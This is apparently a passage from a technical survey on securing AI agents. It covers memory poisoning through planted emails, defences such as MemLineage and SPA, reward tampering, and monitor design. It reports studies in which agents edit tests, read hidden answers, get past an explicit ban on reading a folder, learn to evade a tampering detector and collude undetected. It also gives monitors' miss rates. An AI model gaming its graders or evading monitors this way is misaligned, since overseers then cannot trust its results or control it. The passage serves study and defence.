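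2. The software gives each parent p of an entry c a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced c. It then computes how far to distrust c, on a scale from 0 for trusted to 3 for external:

   distrust(c) = the largest distrust(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ

A memory entry counts as trusted if no parent's weight exceeds the threshold τ. When the agent retrieves an entry, the software verifies the signature and attaches the label. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, a gate checks the entries the action relies on. If one descends from an external source, the gate can refuse the action, ask the user, or replace the suspect value with one from a trusted source.

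The agent may still use untrusted notes to answer questions. Signatures alone would not protect it from malicious content, because its own summary of a malicious document would carry a valid signature.

Ouyang and Hou first tested MemLineage with scripted attacks, in which the agent's behaviour was fixed in advance. Three types of attack always succeeded without a defence and never succeeded with MemLineage. This confirms that the rules work as written, but it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against a real model. In a second test, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document in one session and recalled only the summary in the next. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack succeeded in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. These samples are small enough that the 95% intervals overlap (11% to 47%, and 0% to 16%).

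They also attached the gate to an agent they had deliberately made gullible and gave it six banking tasks. All six attacks succeeded without the gate and none with it. The agent completed two of the six tasks without a defence. It also completed two when the gate only refused payments, but four when the gate could replace suspect values. The replacements came from the benchmark's correct answers, so a real firm would need an equally reliable record of its bills to get the same result.

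In another scripted test, MemLineage preserved all four harmless uses of memory, while removing the memory preserved none. In 13 cases where a sensitive action drew on both trusted and untrusted material, a rule that treated the whole prompt as untrusted blocked every action. Checking each value separately allowed 9 of the 13 and still blocked all the attacker's values.

The protection fails if the software misses a parent or gives it too little weight. Suppose a model estimates the influence as 0.9 for the first rewriting of a note and 30% less at each further step. The fifth rewriting then gets 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. If the threshold τ is 0.3, the note loses its external label and the gate treats it as trusted. The main scripted tests used a simpler rule that gives every retrieved entry full weight. Weights don't fade under this rule, but it also marks notes as untrusted when the agent merely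 had an untrusted entry in view. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on notes without parents. This catches notes whose parents were all missed, but it also blocks sensitive actions based on a reminder that the user saved directly.

### SPA

In CaMeL and ACE, the planner finishes its plan before reading any data. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends this approach to a series of requests. For each request, the planner writes one complete plan in a small language with only six kinds of step. Before any tool runs, a checker works out the secrecy and trust labels that every value will have and rejects the plan if, for example, an untrusted value would reach a payment. The planner doesn't get a second attempt, so it can't keep adjusting a plan until it passes.

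After a plan has run, SPA stores each resulting value with its label and a description of what the value represents. The planner wrote the description before seeing any data, so an attacker's text can't get into it. When the next request arrives, the planner reads only the descriptions. If it needs an old result, it includes a step that retrieves the value with its original label. A quarantined model can summarise stored text, but the summary inherits the label of its source.

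To test this, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests, with later ones depending on earlier results. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

| Version | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks succeeding | Stored results reused when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner can read stored values | 65.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| Planner reads descriptions only | 62.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% |
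| Descriptions only, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% | 89.9% |

Hiding the stored values did little harm, and the planner usually found the result it needed from the description. The label checks, however, stopped about 45% of runs, mostly because legitimate tasks also pass outside data to sensitive tools.

The attack figures are weaker evidence about security. Even the least protected version fixed its plan before reading the current request's tool results, and none of the versions was an ordinary agent. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used only weakly tests delayed poisoning. The last row's 0.2% also includes two runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

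### A false account number, from March to June

In March, the office agent receives an email from someone posing as Northgate Paper, announcing a new bank account. In April, the agent condenses its notes. In June, a genuine Northgate invoice arrives, and Ana asks the agent to pay it.

| | No lineage | MemLineage | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | the planner notes the new account | the note lists the email as its parent and is untrusted | a quarantined model extracts the account, which SPA stores as untrusted |
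| April | the summary reads "Northgate's account is …" | the summary inherits the distrust | any summary keeps the label |
| June | the agent pays the attacker | the gate refuses the account or substitutes the one on the supplier record | the checker rejects any plan that pays the stored account |

Without lineage, the account number appears in June to come from the firm's own notes, and both the invoice and Ana's request are genuine.

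In June, if the payment tool requires trusted inputs, SPA's checker also rejects a plan that pays the right account but takes the amount from the emailed invoice. The amount would have to come from Ana herself or from a purchase order. Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each input as future work, and MemLineage's gate already has them.

If Northgate really had changed banks, both systems would still block the new account. To allow for such cases, Xu and colleagues propose that a note may have more authority than its least trusted source only if the system has recorded the user's confirmation for that particular target and type of action. Ana could phone Northgate and confirm the new account without making anything else in the email trustworthy.

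The supplier record needs the same protection as the payment tool. If the agent copied the false account number into the record in March, and the software treats the record as trusted, MemLineage's gate would replace the attacker's account number with the same number from the record.

### No memory, separate memories or labelled memory

The firm could avoid much of this work by giving the agent no memory. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports that removing the agent's recall tool reduced successful attacks to zero for eight of nine models. The ninth found the planted text in a document store it could still search. When the experimenters also removed that search, no attack succeeded in 905 runs with two models. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, agents without memory took no unauthorised actions but also completed none of the authorised ones, because every task depended on something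 from an earlier conversation.

Separate memories keep more of the agent's usefulness. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which a shared memory returned one user's entries to another, and dividing the memory or checking who owned each entry prevented this. Dividing memory by subject would protect less against poisoning. Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories mostly affect related requests, and March's email and June's payment both concern Northgate, so they would share a memory. Only a new memory for each task would separate them, but the agent would then also forget Northgate's delivery terms and last month's disputed invoice.

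Labelled shared memory discards the least information. It can also let agents learn from each other, as in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), which separates reusable experience from individual users' preferences. But the labels have to be nearly complete. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which blocking the measured leaks required recording 75% to 90% of the lineage. They also suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, so that one outside email doesn't make a whole summary untrusted.

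| Option | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | What the agent forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | planted notes reaching later tasks | text persists in files and document stores | everything |
| Separate memory for each user | leaks and planted notes passing between users | planted notes affect the same user's later tasks | what other users' work taught it |
| Separate memory for each task | the same, and planted notes reaching later tasks | text persists in files and document stores | everything from earlier tasks |
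| Labelled shared memory | sensitive actions based on untrusted notes | missing or wrong labels | little, but it may not act on some of what it remembers |

For the office agent, labelled memory looks best against a fake supplier, provided that the payment gate checks each value and Ana can confirm a genuine change. The choice is different if the planner itself has an unintended goal, such as getting invoices paid early. MemLineage treats a note the agent writes as trusted if it has no untrusted parents, and SPA's planner writes the descriptions that later planners read. Under either system, the planner could leave itself advice on which reasons the monitor tends to accept. Clearing the notes after each task would remove that channel, but agents have also left notes for others in ordinary shared storage.

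## Keeping the agent away from the tests and code that score it

Shared storage can also hold files used to grade the agent during training and testing, such as the tests for its work, a reference solution or the scoring program. An agent that can change these files can raise its score without doing the task, and one that can only read them may still be able to copy the answer.

### When an agent gains by tampering

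Everitt and colleagues use their causal influence diagrams to find out when an agent would gain from interfering with its own reward. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. In a diagram, this requires a directed path from one of the agent's decisions, through what it would influence, to a reward.

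Let A₁ be an action, S₂ the state of the world afterwards, Θ₂ the reward function in use at that point, and R₂ the reward. The designers want the agent to earn reward through its work:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

If the agent can edit the scoring program, it can also earn reward this way:

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

A standard reinforcement-learning agent learns to maximise the reward it observes, so it has no reason to prefer the path through its work.

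Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

R = θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds, so θ_d should be 1 and θ_r should be −1. The program mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks instead, and a user corrects the program if the agent walks past them. The grid also has two squares that switch θ_d and θ_r between −1 and 1. A standard agent does best by setting both to 1 and collecting everything.

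An agent can also leave the reward function alone and falsify what it receives. Let O₂ be what the scorer observes and Θᴼ₂ the relationship between the world and that observation. The path is then

A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂.

On the grid, the agent does this by covering its camera with pictures of diamonds.

Restricting observation can make tampering with the scorer's input more of a problem. If the agent and the scorer share a camera, pictures placed in front of it to fool the scorer also block the agent's own view, which it may need in order to earn more reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears when the two have separate observations. An office planner with its own copy of the invoice records would still have accurate records after falsifying the scorer's copy, so a firm that separates the copies also has to make sure the planner can't write to the scorer's.

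Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely as agents become more capable. They would rather design agents that gain nothing by tampering, for example by having the agent judge all its future plans by its current reward function. On the grid, such an agent still avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks if it takes its own later behaviour into account, because a correction would make it collect diamonds later. If it plans as though its reward function will never change, it neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it ends up collecting diamonds. These results concern idealised agents, and Everitt and colleagues leave practical algorithms as a next step. Designers of language-model agents have mostly tried to limit access instead.

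### Hidden tests and read-only tests

Taking away write access to the scorer removes the arrow from the agent's action to the reward function. Hiding the scorer removes only an information link, so an agent that can't see the scoring program may still be able to damage or replace it. An agent that can read the tests but not change them can still game the reward without tampering, by writing a program that gives the right answers only for those tests.

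Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tried both restrictions on coding agents in *ImpossibleBench*. They took tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, so a test might expect the answer 3 where the instructions imply 2. They told the agents to follow the instructions, report faulty tests and not modify any tests. No correct program could pass, so they counted every pass as cheating. With full access to the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software-repair tasks with one wrong expected value, and on 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other.

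| Access to the tests | Cheating | Success on the original, solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write | frequent | high |
| Read only | lower, especially for models that mostly edit tests | about as high |
| None | near zero | lower |

Under the read-only arrangement, Zhong and colleagues restored the original tests before scoring, so the agent's edits to them didn't count. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1. On the tasks with contradictory tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as programs that recognise a particular test, and these still work when the tests are read-only.

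Hiding the tests prevented nearly all of this. Most of the agents that still passed seem to have written programs general enough to handle unexpected tests. But hiding the tests also made agents worse at the original tasks, probably because they show what a program should do where the instructions are vague.

Feedback from the scorer can also encourage cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit several times and told them which tests had failed, success on the solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83% on average, and cheating on the tasks with contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%. They suggest that agents may be more inclined to cheat after an honest attempt fails.

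Zhong and colleagues reduced cheating without restricting the agent's access by letting it stop and ask for human help when it found an error in the task. Cheating on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Opus 4.1. Stricter instructions also helped. On a set of programming puzzles, the strictest of four prompts reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%.

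In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran ImpossibleBench on four newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. Denison and colleagues had already found in 2024 that language models trained on easily gamed tasks sometimes went on to change their own reward function.

### Graders that accept the wrong work

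Hiding the tests helps only if the tests are good. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) explains that Terminal Bench, a widely used set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, can keep its tests off the agent's machine until just before grading. Even so, an audit found that agents could pass many such tasks without doing the work.

That audit, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks, including two versions of Terminal Bench. The researchers told agents to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended and ran more than 40,000 trials. Further trials on the most promising candidates confirmed that 331 tasks (17.8%) were exploitable. The share ranged from 12.9% to 24.0% across the benchmarks.

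These figures show how many tasks an agent could exploit, but they are only weak evidence of how often agents do so without being asked. Models also responded differently to the instruction to exploit the tasks. In the final round, Claude Opus 4.6 still solved the task honestly in 1,027 of its 2,462 runs, compared with 38 of 2,163 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The audit sorted the 3,632 successful exploits into overlapping categories.

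| Type of exploit | Runs | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Work that passes the tests but does nothing useful | 2,243 | better tests |
| Made-up outputs | 1,071 | recomputing the answer, or testing on new data |
| Reading the scorer's code or the answers | 529 | hiding them |
| Replacing programs or libraries on the machine | 428 | grading on a clean machine |

Only about 15% of the exploits involved reading the scorer's code or the answers, so hiding these files better would not have prevented most of them. Protecting the test files from changes would still have let agents replace other programs on the machine, and a test that relies on a replaced program can give a false result even when the test itself is intact. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, such an agent has tampered with the scorer's inputs.

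Bercovich argues against restricting what the agent may change on the machine. In his experience as a reviewer for Terminal Bench, limited permissions make tasks harder in uninteresting ways, and agents waste time working around the limits. He prefers to give the agent full access and have a second agent try to cheat on each task before it is published. This keeps the tasks realistic but catches only the exploits that the second agent finds.

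Another option is to leave the agent unrestricted on its own machine and grade its work elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested this and three other measures on 13 models from 2024 and 2025. The tasks included cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs, and each had an honest solution. In the basic version, the agent could see grading scripts and related files next to its own, as in many public benchmarks.

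| Measure | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step of the work | 4.4% |
| Removing files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Grading outside the sandbox, with protected files and strict checks on the format of answers | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Removing files mainly limits what the agent can see, and moving the grader mainly limits what it can change. Each reduced exploits by roughly two-fifths, and neither came close to the result of all four together. (The comparison isn't exact, because the measure that moved the grader also made it stricter about formats.)

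With all four measures, agents completed 82.8% of tasks, compared with 83.2% without them, and the difference was not statistically significant. In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, hiding the tests reduced honest success. The results probably differ because Thaman removed files that only the grader needed, whereas the tests in ImpossibleBench also told the agent what its program should do. In one of Thaman's runs, an agent using o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, but it copied the answers from a file meant for the grader. After that file was removed, the same agent solved the task honestly.

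Hidden criteria may also lead agents to cheat. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploits rose sharply in chains of five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against criteria the agent can't see, such as results on unseen data. Thaman interprets this to mean that shortcuts become more attractive when agents can no longer check their own work. Longer chains are also harder in other ways, so the evidence for this is indirect.

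Every model cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, although the opportunities to cheat were the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. A firm that tests its invoice agent only on easy invoices could underestimate how often it will cheat on hard ones.

### Separating the builder of a task from the author of its reward

A reward program can be wrong even if the agent in training never touches it. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem while generating training tasks for agents that operate ordinary software through the screen. Each task needs an instruction, a starting state and a program that computes the reward. Coding agents produce the last two.

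According to Wang and colleagues, a single agent can't be trusted to both build an example of the finished work and write the reward program, because the program then tends to check whether someone repeated the same construction steps instead of whether the task is done. For example, if the agent completes an invoice task by entering a payment in row 12 of a spreadsheet, its reward program might look for an entry in row 12 and reject a correct payment in row 13.

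CUA-Gym therefore gives the two jobs to separate agents with an information barrier between them.

| Material | Builder | Reward author |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and background | can read | can read |
| Scripts that build the starting and finished states | writes them | no access |
| The resulting states | can read | can read through a restricted interface |
| Reward program | no access | writes it |
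| Review after each round | can read | writes it |

The reward program must score the starting state 0 and the finished state 1. The building scripts must run without errors, and an automatic scan of the reward program must find no known shortcuts, such as awarding points just because a file exists. If any check fails, the reward author writes a review and the builder revises its scripts. The system abandons the task after five failed rounds.

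The barrier prevents the reward author from copying the builder's procedure, but it doesn't ensure that either agent understood the instruction. If both use the same model, they might misread it in the same way and agree on the wrong result. Wang and colleagues also filter the tasks that pass by having a panel of models vote on each one and then having a strong model attempt it. These filters removed about 4,400 of 36,500 tasks (12%), leaving 32,112.

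Training on a sample of these tasks raised one model's score on OSWorld-Verified, a separate test of computer use, from 54.5% to 62.1%, and a larger model's from 62.2% to 72.6%. The gains come from the whole process, so they don't show how much the barrier contributed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some reward hacking remains possible. The reward program checks only the final state, so it can't distinguish a careful edit from one that destroyed the file and recreated it.

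### When the answers are within reach

If an agent can access a file that its designers meant to hide, the outcome depends on whether the agent looks for the file and uses it. Roth and colleagues measured this on the 89 tasks in a recent version of Terminal Bench. They deliberately put the tests and the reference solution in a folder called "admin" on the agent's machine. Software recorded every access to these files, so no person or model had to judge whether an agent had cheated.

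The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed the tests or the solution, for five models under five kinds of instruction.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any vulnerability that allows an unintended solution | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
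| Avoid exploiting a possible information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not access files with solutions or tests | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Do not read the contents of the "admin" folder | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

Not every access was an attempt to deceive. The folder's README explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid opening them, so an agent that got no warning broke no explicit rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The later rows are better evidence that agents break rules. In one run with an explicit ban on reading the folder, GLM-5.2 ran the files, reasoning that the ban covered only reading them.

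For four of the five models, specific instructions worked almost as well as removing the files would have. But designers can write such instructions only if they know about the leak, and then they could remove the files instead. Roth and colleagues therefore consider the general warning the most realistic test. Under that warning, the models still accessed the files in between 11.8% and 59.8% of runs. The true rate of reward hacking may have been higher, because the software recorded only the use of the planted files.

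During training at OpenAI in 2026, an agent reached a reference program that OpenAI had meant to hide, and it earned reward for doing so. Keeping the program secret was supposed to make the reward trustworthy. This one case shows that secrecy alone isn't enough, though it doesn't show how common such leaks are.

A leak also does more damage in training than in a test, where it makes one score meaningless, because the reward makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did to earn it. That could include searching for hidden files. Even without further training, an agent that exploits a leak once can do so again. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had agents play ten word-guessing games in a row with the solution hidden in a file. Agents that remembered their earlier games almost always read the file again after reading it once. Agents can also share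 what they learn about a scorer, and some have passed on reward hacks or worked together to fool one.

The designers could reduce this risk by recording access to the reference program, as Roth and colleagues did with their planted files, and giving no reward to any run that opens it. This protects only the files they have thought to watch. Keeping the program off the agent's machine would be safer. The agent would submit its work, and the scorer would run the reference program elsewhere and compare the results. The agent would then have no file to copy, though it could still learn something from its scores.

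### Rating an action the agent did not take

All these measures are meant to keep the agent away from the scorer. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) instead asked how to train an agent that can influence all the feedback it receives, in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*.

In ordinary training, the agent takes an action and receives a rating for that action. If the action interferes with the rating, the agent learns to repeat it. In decoupled approval, the agent uses its policy (its rule for choosing what to do) to choose two actions independently. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

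Suppose the office planner can either pay an invoice, which the supervisor rates 1, or interfere with the rating system, which the supervisor rates 0. Interfering adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, paying earns 1 and interfering earns 0 + 10 = 10, so the planner learns to interfere.

If training is decoupled and the planner interferes in 20% of its turns, the extra 10 points arrive in 20% of turns whichever action the supervisor is rating. This adds 2 points to the average rating of both actions. Paying then averages 3 points and interfering averages 2, so the planner learns to pay.

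In general, let s be the current state, k the action the supervisor rates, δ(s, k) the true rating, and c the amount by which the agent's other action has changed it. Training adjusts the model in proportion to

(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s),

where ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction of change that makes the model more likely to choose k. Because the agent chooses k independently of the action that determines c, the average effect of c is

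E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)] = E[c] × 0 = 0.

The second factor is zero because the model can't make every action more likely at once. On average, then, training proceeds as if nobody had interfered with the ratings.

This proof assumes that interference adds the same amount to every rating. The planner could violate this assumption by raising only the ratings for interference. If it replaced every rating with the same number, the ratings would contain no information and the planner would learn nothing. The method also trains the agent to maximise its rating for each step separately, so the supervisor has to account for each step's long-term consequences when rating it.

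Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's feedback, so it can change the feedback by moving the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
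| Ratings of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from rating each step separately, which reduced tampering from 78% to 18%. An agent trained this way no longer plans ahead to create opportunities for tampering, though it still takes them when they arise. Decoupling reduced the rate to 6%, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. (These figures are for one of the two learning algorithms the researchers tried. With the other, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.)

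The supervisor in this experiment was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so its ratings took long-term consequences into account. People would find it harder to give a coding agent such ratings, because they often can't tell whether a change to a program is good until they run it.

Decoupling also wouldn't have solved OpenAI's problem by itself. Opening a reference program doesn't alter anyone's ratings, so the method has no interference to cancel out. Decoupling would have helped only if a supervisor, asked to rate the step of opening that program, had recognised it as cheating.

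The detector in the table was meant to recognise cheating automatically. Uesato and colleagues first tested it on an agent trained without it, and it caught all of that agent's tampering. But when they used the detector to penalise an agent during training, the agent learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes.

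## What a monitor and the agent it watches should see of each other

The tampering detector that Uesato and colleagues tested worked until its verdicts became part of the agent's training. An agent can therefore learn about a monitor from the monitor's verdicts, even without access to its code. Designers can restrict what the agent learns about the monitor separately from what the monitor sees of the agent. For example, a monitor could read everything the agent writes while the agent knows nothing about the monitor, or it could see only the agent's actions while the agent knows all the monitor's rules.

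### What Claude Code's classifier reads

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that decides whether the coding agent may carry out an action, so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. The monitor, a classifier, reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, such as a command to delete a folder. The software removes the agent's explanations, its descriptions of its own tool calls, and everything the tools returned.

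Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier because the agent could use them to argue for a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It withholds tool results because an outsider's instructions enter the system through them. If a web page contains an instruction to send a file of passwords to a stranger and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier sees only the attempt to send the file, which is enough to refuse it.

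The drawback is that the classifier often can't tell where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or invented it.

A separate program, which Anthropic calls a probe, reads tool results to look for planted instructions. It can add a warning to the text before the agent reads it, but it doesn't control the agent's actions, so hostile text that misleads the probe can't make it approve one.

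The agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without review, but the classifier must approve most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. The classifier first quickly decides whether to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the same input again and reasons before deciding. Claude Code blocks the action only if both decisions are to block.

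When the main agent gives part of a task to a second agent, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so a classifier watching only the second agent would treat everything in those instructions as authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the main agent hands it over. The classifier also reviews the second agent's actions at the end, in case that agent was misled by something it read, and can attach a warning to the results.

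### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (n = 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (n = 52) | Data leaks missed (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
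| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday use because it comes from real mistakes, but it is also the least certain. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Showing the classifier more of the agent's text would probably not have prevented these errors, because the evidence it misjudged was mainly in the user's messages, which it could already read.

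False alarms matter because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would catch about eight of them and block about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. After a block, Claude Code therefore gives the agent the classifier's reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

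Newer figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They could all read the command, so they approved it because of inattention rather than missing information. However, they weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

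Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether the code was public. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. These results don't show that the earlier 17% miss rate has improved, because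 the 52 cases behind that figure were mostly well-meant mistakes, while Apollo's attacks were deliberate.

In another test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. Little of this result can be due to the classifier, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

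### A reviewer that opens files

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, gives more access to its reviewer, a small model that checks actions before they run. The reviewer can open and search files in the user's workspace because, as Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, some actions can't be judged from the command alone. For example, "python script.py" runs the program in script.py but doesn't show what that program does.

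Auto mode handles part of this problem without opening files. If the agent wrote the script during the session, its text is in an earlier tool call, and Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge the script as well as the command that runs it. But if the script was already in the project, its text would normally reach the agent as a tool result, which the classifier never sees. Anthropic covers some of these cases with a default rule against running code from external projects that the agent has no reason to trust.

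Opening files also exposes the reviewer to whatever outsiders have written in them, which is the risk Anthropic avoids. Gomes and McPeak included untrusted instructions in their tests but don't give a miss rate, so we can't tell which design is safer. They report that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations. The 4% includes actions the reviewer was right to block, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4%.

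### When more information helps

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. When it removed the user's messages and left only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested. However, the project information that Anthropic added in response to Apollo's attacks seems to have reduced misses.

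These results are compatible if what matters is who controls the information. The user's messages show what the user has authorised. Ordinary software can check whether a project is public without giving the agent a chance to slant the answer. The agent under review writes its own explanations, and tool results may come from an attacker.

Length could also matter, since Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier for the classifier to read. Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results at the same time, so its experiment can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't report how large the drop was.

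The office agent shows how the source of information affects a decision. Suppose Ana asks the planner to pay Northgate's latest invoice. An attacker's email has announced a new bank account, and the planner proposes to pay 1,400 into it. The table shows what a monitor learns from each input.

| Input | What the monitor learns | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed payment | 1,400 is going to a certain account | whether anyone asked for it |
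| Ana's request | Ana wants to pay Northgate | whether this is Northgate's account |
| The planner's explanation | the planner thinks Northgate has changed banks | whether the planner is right |
| The supplier's email | where the new account number came from | whether Northgate wrote the email |
| Northgate's record, fetched by the monitor's software | the account doesn't match | whether the record is up to date |

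The monitor can block this payment using the first, second and last inputs, without reading anything the planner or the attacker wrote except the payment itself. The email would help a person investigate afterwards, but it could also mislead the monitor into accepting the new account as genuine.

Many decisions have no such record. A monitor can't look up whether a code change contains a subtle, deliberate flaw, or why a planner paid one supplier before another. In those cases, the agent's reasoning may be the best evidence available.

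### Chain of thought as evidence

In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses "monitorability" to mean how easy or hard an AI system is to monitor. METR notes that a written chain of thought may improve monitorability by making cheating and hidden goals easier to detect. For example, two planners might both pay an invoice a week early. One reasons that the office will be closed on the due date, and the other reasons that paying early will avoid questions about a missing delivery. A monitor that sees only the payment can't tell the two planners apart.

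*Unfaithful reasoning can fool chain of thought monitoring* reports that access to an agent's reasoning helped monitors detect subtle sabotage but could be surprisingly ineffective against blatant harm. It also reports that using separate monitors for reasoning and actions, then combining their scores, worked better than using one monitor.

This fits Anthropic's experience. A monitor doesn't need the agent's reasoning to recognise an obviously harmful action, and the reasoning might include an excuse for it. But when the harm is subtle, the action may look normal and the reasoning may contain the only clue. Anthropic regards its classifier and chain-of-thought monitoring as complementary for this reason.

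Separate monitors also prevent the agent's reasoning from influencing the judgement of its actions. Suppose one monitor reads only actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones, another reads only reasoning and misses 30%, and the software blocks an action if either objects. If their errors are independent, together they miss

0.17 × 0.30 ≈ 5%.

However, their combined false alarm rate is nearly the sum of their separate rates. If the first monitor blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and the second blocks 2%, together they block about 2.4%. The real miss rate would also probably be higher than 5%, because the monitors' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, especially if both use the same model.

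An agent's reasoning is useful evidence to a monitor only if it reflects what determines the agent's behaviour. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a test of this with agents that set prices for competing firms. The researchers made the agents more or less collusive by altering the numbers inside the model while it was generating text. The agents' profits ranged from just above the competitive level to 78% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. But a model that read their reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. The researchers repeated the test with a panel of seven models, and none detected the change either.

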